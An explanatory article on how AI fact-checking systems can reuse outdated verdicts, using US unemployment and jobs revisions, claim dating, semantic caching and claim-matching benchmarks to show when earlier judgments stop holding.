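# Stale verdicts: when AI reuses past judgments on claims whose truth has changed

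## What a stale verdict is and where old judgments enter an AI fact-check

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement is true. Much of that software now relies on an AI judge, a large language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text) that gives verdicts on claims or on the answers of other AI systems. A claim is a statement that can be true or false once the date, the place and the things it refers to are clear. A verdict is a recorded judgment on a claim, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". An AI judge is retrieval-based if it looks up documents or earlier verdicts before it answers.

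A stale verdict was right for its date but is wrong for the date on which someone reuses it, so the original check may have been flawless. *Time-Aware Evidence Ranking for Fact-Checking* (Allein, Augenstein and Moens, 2020) contrasts the claim that smoking increases the risk of cancer with the claim that face masks are obligatory on public transport. A verdict on the smoking claim holds for good, but the mask claim was true in many cities in 2020 and false in the same cities a few years later.

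### The example of US unemployment

Take the claim "US unemployment is 4.0%". On December 5, 2026 it is true, and it had been true for one day. The November rate of 4.0% came out at 8:30 a.m. on Friday, December 4, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly jobs release of the US agency that measures employment. Until that minute the latest figure was October's, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put at 4.1%. The August figure came out on September 4, and the calendar of the Bureau of Labor Statistics set the September figure for October 2. A judge that looked up the newest release after each of those dates would have reached these verdicts:

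| Release date (2026) | Month covered | Rate | "US unemployment is 4.0%" | "US unemployment is 4.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 4 | August | 4.1% | refuted | supported |
| October 2 | September | 4.2% | refuted | refuted |
| November 6 | October | 4.1% | refuted | supported |
| December 4 | November | 4.0% | supported | refuted |

Suppose a judge checks the 4.0% claim on November 10 and correctly stores "refuted". If it reuses that verdict on December 5, it tells a reader that a true statement is false. Age alone is a poor guide to whether a verdict still holds. A "supported" verdict on the 4.1% claim from September is stale in October, right again in November and stale again in December.

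A claim's precision also affects whether its verdict goes stale. A monthly change of a tenth of a point is well within the survey's margin of error, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at about 0.3 points when the rate is near 6%. The looser claim "US unemployment is about 4%" would have been rated "supported" in all four months, so a system could have stored that verdict in September and reused it in December without harm.

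### One check from start to finish

CheckThat!, a lab that runs competitions in automated fact-checking, divides the work into five steps. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) lists them in order: finding the claims worth checking, seeing whether anyone has already checked them, gathering evidence, verifying each claim against that evidence, and writing a short explanation.

Say a user pastes in a sentence from a speech: "Unemployment is 4.0% and wages are up 3% on the year." The system first splits it, because the two halves could get different verdicts. The fact-checking pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a language model to extract atomic claims, each stating a single fact. It then fetches the five best pieces of evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia in one version and Google Search in another, and a second model call labels the claim.

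Before it gathers new evidence, the system may look for an earlier verdict on the same claim. Comparing exact words would fail to match "unemployment is 4%" with "the jobless rate stands at four percent", so most systems compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The designer picks a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match.

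This calculation does not include the date a claim was made unless the text itself contains it. If one person types "US unemployment is 4.0%" in November and another types it in December, the two claims produce identical embeddings and a perfect score of 1, although the first is false and the second is true.

If the system finds no usable verdict, it searches for documents and gives them to the judge with the claim. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes judging in general as a function. The function takes the thing to evaluate, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, reference material, and it returns a result, an explanation and feedback. In a fact-check, the thing to evaluate is the claim, and the reference material is whatever the search returned. For the wage half of the sentence, the search would ideally return the December 4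 release, which shows average hourly earnings up 3.0% over twelve months. The judge returns "supported", and the system may store that verdict for the next person who asks.

### Why systems reuse verdicts

The most obvious reasons to reuse a past verdict are money and time. A fresh check requires paying for a search, downloading several pages and running the language model. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) puts the total time at more than three seconds for a typical question, compared with 5 milliseconds for returning a saved answer. False claims also come back, often for years and in slightly different wording, so a service that checks each one from scratch pays again for work it has already done.

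Reuse also keeps a service consistent, because two users who ask about the same claim on the same afternoon get the same stored verdict. Two fresh checks could give them opposite verdicts, since language-model judges are not very steady. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give answer A a higher score than answer B when it scores them separately but not prefer A when it compares them directly, and that the wording of the instructions can shift results.

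Reusing a past verdict can also be more accurate than checking again. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four sets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when evidence selected by human annotators replaced the documents the systems had retrieved. On one of the four sets, climate claims from social media, the language models did worse with search results than with no evidence. A professional's fact-check rests on evidence that a person found and read. A system that discards that fact-check because it might be old, and then runs its own search, may well replace a sound verdict with a bad one. Always checking again therefore takes extra work and, for claims whose truth has not changed, sometimes makes the verdict worse.

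### Where an old judgment gets in

Old judgments enter most visibly at the step that looks for an existing fact-check. The judge finds a published article on what appears to be the same claim and adopts its conclusion. This can happen unintentionally, because fact-checking articles rank well in ordinary web searches. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) deliberately put such articles first in its evidence search, then used a language model to delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict, so that the judge could not simply copy it. The article's figures remain, and they are as old as the article. For example, a November article on unemployment would still contain "4.1 percent" after its verdict was deleted.

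An old verdict can also shape the text that readers see. The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* writes full fact-checking articles, and its designers gave the model the original fact-checker's verdict so that it would write toward a settled conclusion. Given a stale verdict, the same system would write a fluent article, with citations, defending the wrong conclusion.

A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them twice. A semantic cache returns a saved answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one, usually by the similarity score described above. Similarity alone is a weak test of whether the old answer applies. Mansoor and colleagues collected 20 pairs of questions that look alike but ask about different things, such as the prices of two iPhone models, and a similarity test alone would have accepted all 20. A second filter, which compared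 the names in the two questions, stopped 15. Caches can also hold material from earlier in the process, such as evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) saved the five most relevant sentences for each of 2,035 claims, and every later step read from that store. This is good practice in an experiment because any difference in the results must then come from the models and not from the search. A live service built the same way would keep issuing new verdicts based on old evidence, and the date on each verdict would not show how old the evidence was.

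AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks over many steps, often keep notes for themselves, and these notes can include verdicts. When the facts change, the store of notes ends up with several versions of the same note. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested whether similarity search finds the current one. It used 468 facts that had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rode for, stored every version, and asked for the current one. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. This is roughly chance, as one would expect, because "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about Sagan's team about equally well. Sorting the two closest notes by date put the current one first 92.5% of the time. Even so, for 97% of the questions the top five results still included both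 an outdated version and the current one, so a judge that received all five would have to choose between them.

Sometimes no newer version of the note exists. *STALE* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell that a later observation has made an old memory invalid when nothing explicitly links the two. A fact-checking agent could face this problem if it saved a note that a certain minister can block a bill, then read a news story that announces a new cabinet but doesn't mention the bill.

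Outdated documents can cause the same error without any stored verdict. On October 9, Newsroom America's *BLS* (2026) reported that unemployment had changed little in September, at 4.2%. The article is still accurate about September, but if a search in December ranks it first and the judge ignores the month, the judge will refute "US unemployment is 4.0%" even if that is the current rate. Official pages carry the same risk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Archived News Releases* opens with a caution that later releases may have revised the data in older ones.

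Finally, old judgments can come from the model itself. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data hold little or nothing. Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may not be aware of later events. Claude Fable 5.1 already had this gap at release, since it came out on September 1, 2026 with a June cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The unemployment rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October, so a judge with a June cutoff that answers from training alone has only recent figures that point to "refuted" for the 4.0% claim. Li and colleagues describe a judge that has to choose between an answer that follows current World Health Organization guidance on COVID-19 and one that follows the 2020 guidance. The judge may prefer the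 old answer if its training stopped too early.

### Four faults that look alike

A user who gets a wrong answer from a stored verdict cannot see why it is wrong. The error has four common causes, which need different fixes.

A verdict can be wrong from the start. The November 6 jobs release gives unemployment rates both with and without seasonal adjustment, which removes regular yearly swings such as the rush of young people into the labour force each June. The headline rate is the adjusted one. The unadjusted rate is 4.0% for September and 3.9% for October. A judge that reads the unadjusted September figure on November 10 and marks "US unemployment is 4.0%" as supported has made an error that a careful reader could have caught that day. On December 4 the headline rate reaches 4.0%, so anyone who audits the store after that date will find nothing wrong. Preventing this error requires a better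 check, because no rule about a verdict's age would catch it.

A stale verdict is the reverse case. A judge that read the correct column was right to return "refuted" on November 10, but the new figure made that verdict wrong on December 4. The system needs some way to detect that the verdict is out of date.

A system can also apply a correct, current verdict to a claim about a different date or place. "US unemployment is 4.0%" is supported as of December 4. Reusing that verdict for "unemployment in Washington is 4.0%" would be wrong, since Newsroom America gave the District of Columbia's rate as 5.7% in August. Reusing it for "US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2025" would also be wrong, since the rate was 4.5% that month. These errors differ from staleness because the reuse would have been wrong even one minute after the system stored the verdict. The system matched the verdict to the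 wrong claim, so even a very short expiry time would not prevent the error.

The last fault occurs when a source revises its estimate of a past value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published the unemployment rate for November 2025 as 4.6%, and now gives it as 4.5%. A judge that had marked "US unemployment was 4.6% in November 2025" as supported was right on the evidence available then, but its verdict is now wrong. Because the claim names its month, a system that sets expiry times by how often unemployment changes would treat the verdict as permanent, and would keep repeating it until it received notice of the revision.

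## Fixing the date a claim is about

The claim "US unemployment is 4.0%" is true in some months and false in others, so a judge has to determine which month it refers to before reusing an earlier verdict or checking the claim afresh. Speakers rarely name the month, and listeners fill it in without noticing, but software has to do this as a separate step.

Four dates matter, and they can all differ. Suppose a senator says on December 2, 2026 that US unemployment is 4.1%, and on December 5 a reader asks an AI judge whether the claim is true.

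| Date | In this example |
|---|---|
| When someone said it | December 2 |
| The period it is about (its reference time) | October, the latest month with a published rate on December 2 |
| When the evidence came out | November 6 for October's rate, December 4 for November's |
| When the judge checked it | December 5 |

The senator was right on December 2, when the newest official rate was 4.1%. Anyone who repeats the sentence on December 5 is wrong, because the newest rate by then is 4.0%. A voter deciding whether to trust the senator needs to know if the claim was true on December 2, but a student about to put the number in an essay needs to know if it is true on December 5. Published fact-checks mostly cover what a named person said on a particular day. Even if a fact-check is correct, a judge that uses it to tell the student what is true today is answering the wrong question.

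Even the reference time in the table involves a choice. Taken literally, "is" means December 2, but nobody measured unemployment that day. The official survey asks about one week in each month, generally the week that contains the 12th. When the senator spoke, interviewers had already collected the November answers behind the 4.0% rate, but the government had not yet published the rate. A strict judge could say that unemployment was already 4.0% and the senator was wrong. Most people would read the sentence as "according to the latest figures", which seems the better rule for official statistics. Whichever rule a system adopts, it has to apply it consistently, or its stored verdicts will not be comparable.

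### Does the claim change, or only its truth?

Philosophers disagree about what happens when a sentence like this goes from false to true. Temporalists think that "US unemployment is 4.0%" expresses a single proposition (the claim a sentence expresses, as distinct from its words), which was false in early November and is true in December. The logician Arthur Prior, who defended this view, pointed out that he often forgot the date and could still communicate well. Eternalists, following Gottlob Frege, think the date is part of the proposition, so the sentence expresses one proposition in November and a different one in December, and neither changes its truth value.

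According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main argument for eternalism is that propositions need stable truth values if they are to be what people think and tell each other. The main argument for temporalism, made especially by philosophers who believe that reality itself changes over time, is that accurate reasoning needs tensed propositions. Mark Richard made a well-known case for eternalism in 1981. Suppose Mary believed in 1973 that Nixon was president, and she has never given up a belief. It doesn't follow that she believes Nixon is president today, but it would seem to follow if her 1973 belief had no date in it. Temporalists can reply that people update such beliefs as time passes.

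A store of undated verdicts goes wrong just as Mary would, because nothing updates it. The two views suggest repairs that differ in the store's key, the label the system uses to look up a saved verdict. An eternalist store puts the date in the key, so it has one entry for "US unemployment is 4.0%, October 2026", marked refuted, and another for "US unemployment is 4.0%, November 2026", marked supported. When the December rate comes out, a lookup for December finds nothing and the system runs a new check. A temporalist store can leave the date out of the key, but then the saved verdict has to be a timeline: refuted from November 6, supported from December 4, with no end date yet. After finding the entry, the system must test whether the timeline covers the date in question.

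Both views require a date and differ only on where to put it. Neither allows an undated key with an undated verdict, which is what a plain semantic cache saves. Putting the date in the key is safer, because a missing entry for the right date leads to an unnecessary check rather than a wrong answer. But an overly precise date causes needless rechecking. If the key contained the calendar day, the system would recheck a monthly figure about thirty times for each new number, and would recheck every day whether smoking causes cancer. The period in the key should match the period over which the fact can change: a month for the unemployment rate, a term for an office-holder, and none for the link between smoking and cancer.

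### Attaching a date automatically

Zhuang (2025), in *PASS-FC*, built a fact-checking system that attaches a "claim period" to every claim before it searches. If the claim contains a date, the system copies it. If the claim contains a relative phrase such as "three years ago", the system counts back from the date of the check. If it contains neither, the claim period is the date of the check itself. Zhuang's example is a themed zone at the Universal Studios park in Singapore, with a check dated December 21, 2024:

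| Claim | Claim period |
|---|---|
| "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone in 2010." | 2010 |
| "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone three years ago." | December 21, 2021 |
| "Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone." | December 21, 2024 |

A language model works out the time a claim is about. It is instructed to use only the claim and its context, and to write "Now" when they give no time. The program then replaces "Now" with the date of the check. This matters in experiments because people labelled the test claims months or years before the model saw them, so a model that used today's date would judge them for the wrong day. The judge may then return "supported" only if the evidence covers the whole claim period. The Madagascar zone once existed but was gone by 2024, so old pages about it can't support the undated claim.

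The verdict on the claim that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors depends on the date. An ordinary search turns up pages from 2024 that give that number. The claim came from a set that Zhuang dated to July 26, 2023, so PASS-FC searched for 2023 figures, found 93, and returned "contradicted". The same search results put the number at 94 in 2020, 93 in 2021 and 92 in 2022, so this claim, like the one about unemployment, was true, then false, then true again.

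Zhuang measured how much the dates help by removing them. With GPT-4o mini as the model, average accuracy over five sets of claims fell from 76.0% to 74.1%. This 1.9-point drop was the largest from removing any one component, but removing the filter for credible sources lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Zhuang also found that repeating a run two months later could shift accuracy by up to half a point, so the ranking of the components means little. The largest drop on a single set was 3.8 points, or about nine claims out of 233, and every claim in that set had the same rough date.

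The "Now" rule only tests whether a claim is true now. If a user pastes in a sentence from a 2019 speech and the surrounding text gives no date, PASS-FC will check it against today's figures and may refute a claim that was correct in 2019. It also gets relative phrases wrong, because "three years ago" in that speech means 2016 and PASS-FC counts back from the day of the check. A system that accepts old material needs the date of the statement as a separate input, and should prompt the user for it if it can't find one.

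### Claims that are hard to date

Sometimes no figure exists for the month in a claim. The US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped the collection of October's unemployment data, and National Mortgage News' *US payrolls rise 64,000 after October drop, unemployment up* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect it afterwards. The right verdict on "US unemployment was 4.5% in October 2025" is therefore "not enough evidence", and that verdict will not change. A judge that uses the September or November rate instead is giving a verdict without evidence for October.

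Evidence about one date does not refute a claim about another. Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024) ran into this problem in *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* when they made test claims by changing the dates in existing ones. One new claim was that the model Ashley Graham was on a magazine cover in 2018. The evidence was that she appeared on two *Vogue* covers in 2017, which doesn't rule out a cover in 2018, but the procedure labelled the claim "refuted". Two human assessors checked 300 claims from each of the two new sets and found that 2% to 3% of the labels were wrong. All of these claims had been labelled supported or refuted when the evidence was insufficient to decide.

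A single sentence can also need several dates. In an example from Barik and colleagues, the claim is that the actor Henry Condell published a book in 1623 and performed in plays in 1620. Evidence that he left the stage in 1619 refutes the claim, even if he did publish the book. Their system gives each event its own date and verdict. It rejects the whole claim if any event is false, and accepts it only if every event is confirmed. Storing the separate verdicts is more useful than storing the combined one, because someone may later repeat only the part about the book.

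Records and streaks depend on every earlier figure in the series. November's 4.0% was below every monthly rate from March to October, so on December 5 the claim "unemployment is at its lowest since March" is true. If December's rate is 4.2%, that claim will become false in January, but "November's rate was the lowest since March" will still be true. The key for a record claim needs the start and end dates of the comparison, and speakers often leave out both.

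A poll's date is the period when its interviews took place. Say a firm questions voters from November 3 to 6, parliament votes on a bill on November 9, and the firm publishes on November 12 that a majority supports the bill. A system that dates the poll by its publication will treat it as a measure of opinion after the vote, even though nobody in the sample knew the result. The claim "54% backed the bill in the firm's poll of November 3 to 6" can have a permanent verdict, unlike "Most voters back the bill," which another firm's poll may already contradict.

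Legal claims need a place as well as a date. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected claims from chatbot answers to questions that people in Japan had asked about online rumours. One claim is that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, which their annotators marked as refuted as of February 15, 2026. Without "in Japan", the verdict would be wrong for the United States, where patients commonly get a bill. Dates are harder, because a legislature can pass a law months before it takes effect. A July headline can accurately report that a state has banned something that stays legal until January. To judge whether it is legal, the system needs the date the law takes effect, which the story may not give.

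Some claims say that nothing has happened yet. Another in the Japanese collection is that no decision to abolish a particular tax exemption has been announced. The annotators' rule was to mark such claims as supported if none of the pages they had collected mentioned an announcement. That is reasonable, but the verdict is then based only on finding no announcement up to the day of the search. It can be out of date the next day, and a reader can't tell this from the claim's wording.

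Claims about office-holders are easier, since one verdict can apply to every date between the start and end of a term. Barik and colleagues cite evidence that Matteo Renzi was president of the Province of Florence from 2004 to 2009. The same verdict on whether he held that office applies to 2006 and 2008. Mistakes cluster around the handover, when the winner of an election doesn't yet hold the office but news stories already use the new title.

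A running total of deaths only rises unless someone corrects the count. "More than 225,000 people are dead due to covid-19" therefore stays true once it is true, so a system can keep a "supported" verdict but not a "refuted" one. The checker still has to choose a count. For October 30, 2020, PASS-FC first found a total of 219,660 from two days earlier and rejected the claim. On a second search it found 222,625 from the same source for October 30 and 226,711 from CNN's Spanish service, and accepted the claim. The language model's written reasoning includes the false statement that 222,625 is above 225,000, so it reached the right verdict through an arithmetic error. Only CNN's figure supports that verdict. The claim also doesn't name a country. These are US counts, and the worldwide total was already above a million.

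### When a past figure changes

Including a date in the key keeps a verdict about one month from being reused for a later month, but the verdict can still become outdated if the data for that month is revised. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises its monthly count of US jobs.

On July 3, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. On August 1 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) cut that to 14,000. It also cut May from 144,000 to 19,000, which made the two months together 258,000 jobs lower than in the July release. On September 5 it changed June again, to a loss of 13,000, a figure that the economics blog Calculated Risk (2025), in *August Employment Report*, reproduced from the release. These are the verdicts that a careful judge would have given after each release:

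| Claim | July 3, 2025 | August 1 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The US gained 147,000 jobs in June 2025" | supported | refuted | refuted |
| "The US gained jobs in June 2025" | supported | supported | refuted |
| "The first official estimate for June 2025 was a gain of 147,000 jobs" | supported | supported | supported |

Each claim is about a named month, and June was over before the first verdict, so the change came from the evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it makes monthly revisions because it receives more reports from businesses and government agencies after the first estimate and because it recalculates its seasonal adjustments.

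The revision also affected claims that never mentioned June. After the August 1 release, Calculated Risk counted 54 consecutive months of job growth through July 2025. Five weeks later, June was revised to a loss, the first since 2020 according to the Washington Examiner's *Economy added just 22,000 jobs in August* (2025). On the new figures, the streak had ended in May, after 52 months. A system that looked only for stored claims containing "June 2025" would have missed the 54-month claim.

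Revisions this large are not unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a gain of 22,000 jobs for August 2025, then a loss of 4,000, and by December a loss of 26,000. It first estimated the May 2026 gain at 172,000, then cut it to 129,000 and later to 63,000, as the exchange operator CME Group noted in its summary of the July figures. Revisions can also go up. On November 6, 2026, the bureau raised August 2026 from 133,000 to 186,000 and September from 29,000 to 60,000. Its December 4 release then took a combined 78,000 off September and October, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). A designer can't assume that the second estimate is final or predict whether the third will be higher or lower.

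The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the survey's seasonally adjusted figures once a year. The revision released on January 9, 2026 lowered November 2025's rate from 4.6% to 4.5%. So although the jobs figure and the unemployment rate appear in the same press release, a verdict on the jobs figure is provisional for at least two months, while a verdict on the unemployment rate is fairly safe until the next January.

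When data are revised, the question "Was it true when said?" can have two answers. Someone who said on July 10, 2025 that the US had gained 147,000 jobs in June reported the official figure accurately, but the figure was badly off. A fact-check should use the July release to judge the speaker's honesty and the latest release to judge the economy. Economists call each published version of a series a vintage. A stored verdict on a revisable figure should record both the period the claim is about and the vintage of the data behind the verdict. With only the period, the system can't detect that its evidence has been replaced.

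### How well models choose the period

*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) tested whether language models can find the right stretch of time for a real claim. It paired 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations with 400 data series from the website Our World in Data, such as greenhouse gas emissions by country and year. Annotators read each published fact-check and marked the relevant series and years. Other annotators, who didn't see the fact-check, then gave a verdict from the marked data. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

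The models had to find the series and the years themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.57% of the verdicts right and GPT-5.2 got 62.86%, a difference of two claims out of 280. About 54% of all the claims in the collection are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score within about ten points of either model. Both models have successors, which may well do better.

Strong and Vlachos score the choice of data for each claim by multiplying an F1 score for the series by the overlap between the model's years and the annotators' years. The F1 score is high only if the model picks most of the right series and few wrong ones. The overlap is the number of years in both sets divided by the number in either. Gemini had the best average, 27.87 out of 100. Because the score is a product, it doesn't show whether the models were worse at choosing the series or the years.

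The overlap also hides small errors that matter, because a claim about change over time can depend more on its end points than on the years between them. In 2021 Boris Johnson made a claim about Britain's emissions and economic growth. Gemini correctly began the comparison in 1990 but ended it in 2019, while the annotators ended it in 2020. The overlap is 30 years out of 31, or 0.97, but the missing year is the first year of the pandemic. The original fact-checkers faulted Johnson for using figures that left that year out, and Gemini used the shorter period to support him.

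Niwa and colleagues tested a simpler approach, telling the model the date. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, has 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to 85 questions, and the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Each label holds as of a recorded reference time, a feature missing from all 14 earlier benchmarks they compared. They gave six models the same claims with and without a line stating the reference time and telling the model to judge as of that date. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the three labels (supported, refuted, not enough information), weighting each equally regardless of how common it is.

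| Model | No evidence, no date | No evidence, date stated | Up to ten web pages, no date | Up to ten web pages, date stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.418 | 0.458 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.437 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.474 | 0.624 | 0.618 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.489 | 0.581 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.700 | 0.705 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.707 |

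Without evidence, five of the six models did slightly worse when given the date. With web pages, adding the date raised Llama-3.1-Swallow's score by 0.063, the largest change in the experiment, and barely changed the others' scores. The change was statistically significant for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Qwen3-Swallow and Mistral-Nemo-Ja in at least one of the conditions, which included two where the models received only the page that the annotators had cited. It was never significant for the other three models, which include the two strongest.

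Models often make poor use of a date on its own, but this result is only weak evidence that adding a date to the prompt won't fix stale verdicts, because the date added little information in this experiment. The reference time was the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim named another, so the pages already showed the world on about the right day. About half of the questions, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, have the same answer on any date. A harder test would give a model the same claim twice, with two dates that call for opposite verdicts and pages from both periods mixed together.

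## Matching a new claim to an earlier verdict

Once a system knows what period a claim is about, it can look for an earlier fact-check that covers the claim. This is called claim matching. People repeat claims often enough to make it worthwhile. For example, *That is a Known Lie* (Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues, 2020) mentions a claim that Donald Trump had made more than 80 times.

### From the new claim to the old verdict

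Suppose a reader pastes "The jobless rate in America is four percent" into a system that holds 200,000 fact-checks on December 5, 2026. The system first computes an embedding of the claim. It already has one for every stored claim, so it can rank them by similarity and keep the closest 50 or so as candidates. Many systems also use BM25, an older formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 takes little compute and works well with names, but it doesn't count "jobless" as a match for "unemployment".

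A second model, the reranker, then processes the new claim together with each candidate and reorders the list. An embedding model processes each sentence separately, so a small difference, such as "October" instead of "November", can be lost in the comparison. A reranker at least has both words in its input, but it is too slow to run on 200,000 pairs, so it runs only on the candidates.

Next the system checks whether the best candidate covers the new claim. It can accept any pair that scores above a threshold, or it can use a language model to decide. If it accepts the match, it transfers the verdict, which means it gives the new claim the old claim's label.

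Most research on claim matching stops at producing a ranked list of possible matches. That suits a human fact-checker, who can skim ten results and will notice if one is about the wrong year. An AI judge working alone has to decide whether an earlier verdict covers the new claim, and any mistake goes straight to the reader.

### How the task developed

Shaar and colleagues made this lookup a research task and built two datasets for it. The first draws on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, whose reports on debates and speeches sometimes link a politician's statement to one of the site's earlier fact-checks. From 78 events between 2012 and 2019, the researchers collected 768 such pairs. For each statement, a system had to find the right fact-check among 16,636. The second dataset paired 1,000 tweets with articles from the site Snopes.

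A system did well if it ranked claims that "can help verify" the new one above claims that can't. A claim can help verify another without sharing its verdict. In one of the pairs, the debate line is that Hillary Clinton wants to give amnesty, and the matching fact-check is about whether she wants open borders. A fact-checker would want to see that article, but amnesty and open borders are different policies, so a verdict on one doesn't settle the other.

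The CheckThat! lab took up the task in 2020 and later offered it in English and Arabic. By 2021 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact was testing a similar tool internally, according to the survey *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021).

Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, worked with WhatsApp tiplines in India, phone numbers to which people forward suspicious messages. They count two messages as a match if one fact-check can serve both. Their simplest method matched messages whose similarity exceeded a threshold. With the same embedding model, the best threshold was 0.78 for English and 0.96 for Bengali and Tamil. The live system, which supports more than 12 fact-checking organisations, groups messages automatically only above 0.95. A person confirms or rejects less similar pairs.

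The datasets then grew. Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023) introduced MultiClaim in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*. It links 28,092 social media posts to a pool of 205,751 fact-checks in 39 languages. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) describes how methods moved from ranking by embeddings, to models that predict whether one text follows from another, and then to large language models that rerank the candidates.

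### SemEval-2025 Task 7

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim-matching competition run as part of SemEval, a yearly series in language processing. The competition drew 179 registrations, and 31 teams submitted test results. The training data came from MultiClaim, and the organisers collected newer posts, published up to March 2024, for testing. In the monolingual track, the post and fact-check were in the same language, and there were 4,276 test posts in ten languages. In the crosslingual track, they could be in different languages, and there were 4,000 test posts and a pool of 272,447 fact-checks.

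Each system returned ten fact-checks per post. The score, success@10, is the share of posts with at least one correct fact-check among the ten.

| System | Same language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI (winner of both tracks) | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| TIFIN India | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| RACAI | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| E5-Large, an embedding model with no extra training | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| BM25 on English translations | 0.812 | 0.603 |

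TIFIN India followed the usual steps of translating everything into English, fetching 50 candidates by embedding, having a large language model rerank them, and merging the two rankings. RACAI trained one multilingual embedding model on the task, used no reranker, and got practically the same score in the monolingual track.

These are good results for a search tool, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a machine can safely transfer a verdict. Every test post has at least one correct fact-check in the pool, so a system never has to conclude that nobody has checked the claim. It also isn't penalized for the nine other results it returns. If a post says "unemployment is 4.0%" and the system returns ten fact-checks about ten different months, it succeeds as long as the one linked to the post is among them.

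The organisers also estimate that text alone is not enough for about 15% of the links, because part of the claim is in a picture or video. The winner still scored 96%, which suggests that matching the topic is often nearly enough to reach the top ten.

A team's own figures can also be far from the official ones. In *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Azadi, Zamani and colleagues (2025) report 92% for the monolingual track and 85% for the crosslingual one, but they scored 0.549 and 0.554 on the organisers' test set.

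### Does the same claim about another date count as a match?

The definitions behind these datasets don't settle whether matched claims must have the same verdict. Shaar and colleagues say they don't try to define a good match formally and instead trust the fact-checkers' links. They collected truth labels but did not use them in their experiments, so the scoring did not depend on whether the two claims had the same verdict. In MultiClaim and SemEval, a fact-checker's link also counts as the correct answer.

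Kazemi and colleagues come closest to a usable rule, which is to match two claims if one fact-check could cover both. This would separate claims that need different figures. But most of their annotators weren't fact-checkers, and asking them to imagine such a fact-check didn't work, so the annotators rated similarity on a four-point scale instead. They marked two messages about a coming military lockdown in Mumbai as only "Somewhat Similar". One message said the lockdown would last seven days to two weeks, while the other said ten days from Saturday and added the city of Pune.

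*MultiClaimNet* (2025) describes a set of 7,700 claim pairs in which software used a similarity score to assign about half of the "similar" and "dissimilar" labels. If that score ignores the month in a claim, those labels can't help distinguish claims by month.

The way researchers collect the pairs also hides the problem. A post usually gets its link because a fact-checker was writing about that post or that week's rumour, and Pikuliak and colleagues warn that some fact-checks may have been written about the very post used in the test. So the post and the fact-check tend to share a date, even though nobody requires it. One of the Snopes pairs links an October 2018 tweet from *Elle* magazine, which said that Kim Kardashian and Kanye West were splitting up, to a fact-check of the claim that they announced a divorce that month. Kardashian filed for divorce in February 2021. If the same tweet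 had been posted then, a matching system would still rank that fact-check at or near the top, and the verdict would be wrong.

One step in preparing the SemEval data could add mismatches. When two posts shared a fact-check and one was also linked to a second fact-check, the organisers linked the other post to that second fact-check too. This recovered 3,351 pairs. The step is reasonable when both posts make the same claim. But if one post makes two claims, say one about October and one about the whole year, a post that makes only the October claim could be linked to a fact-check of the whole-year claim.

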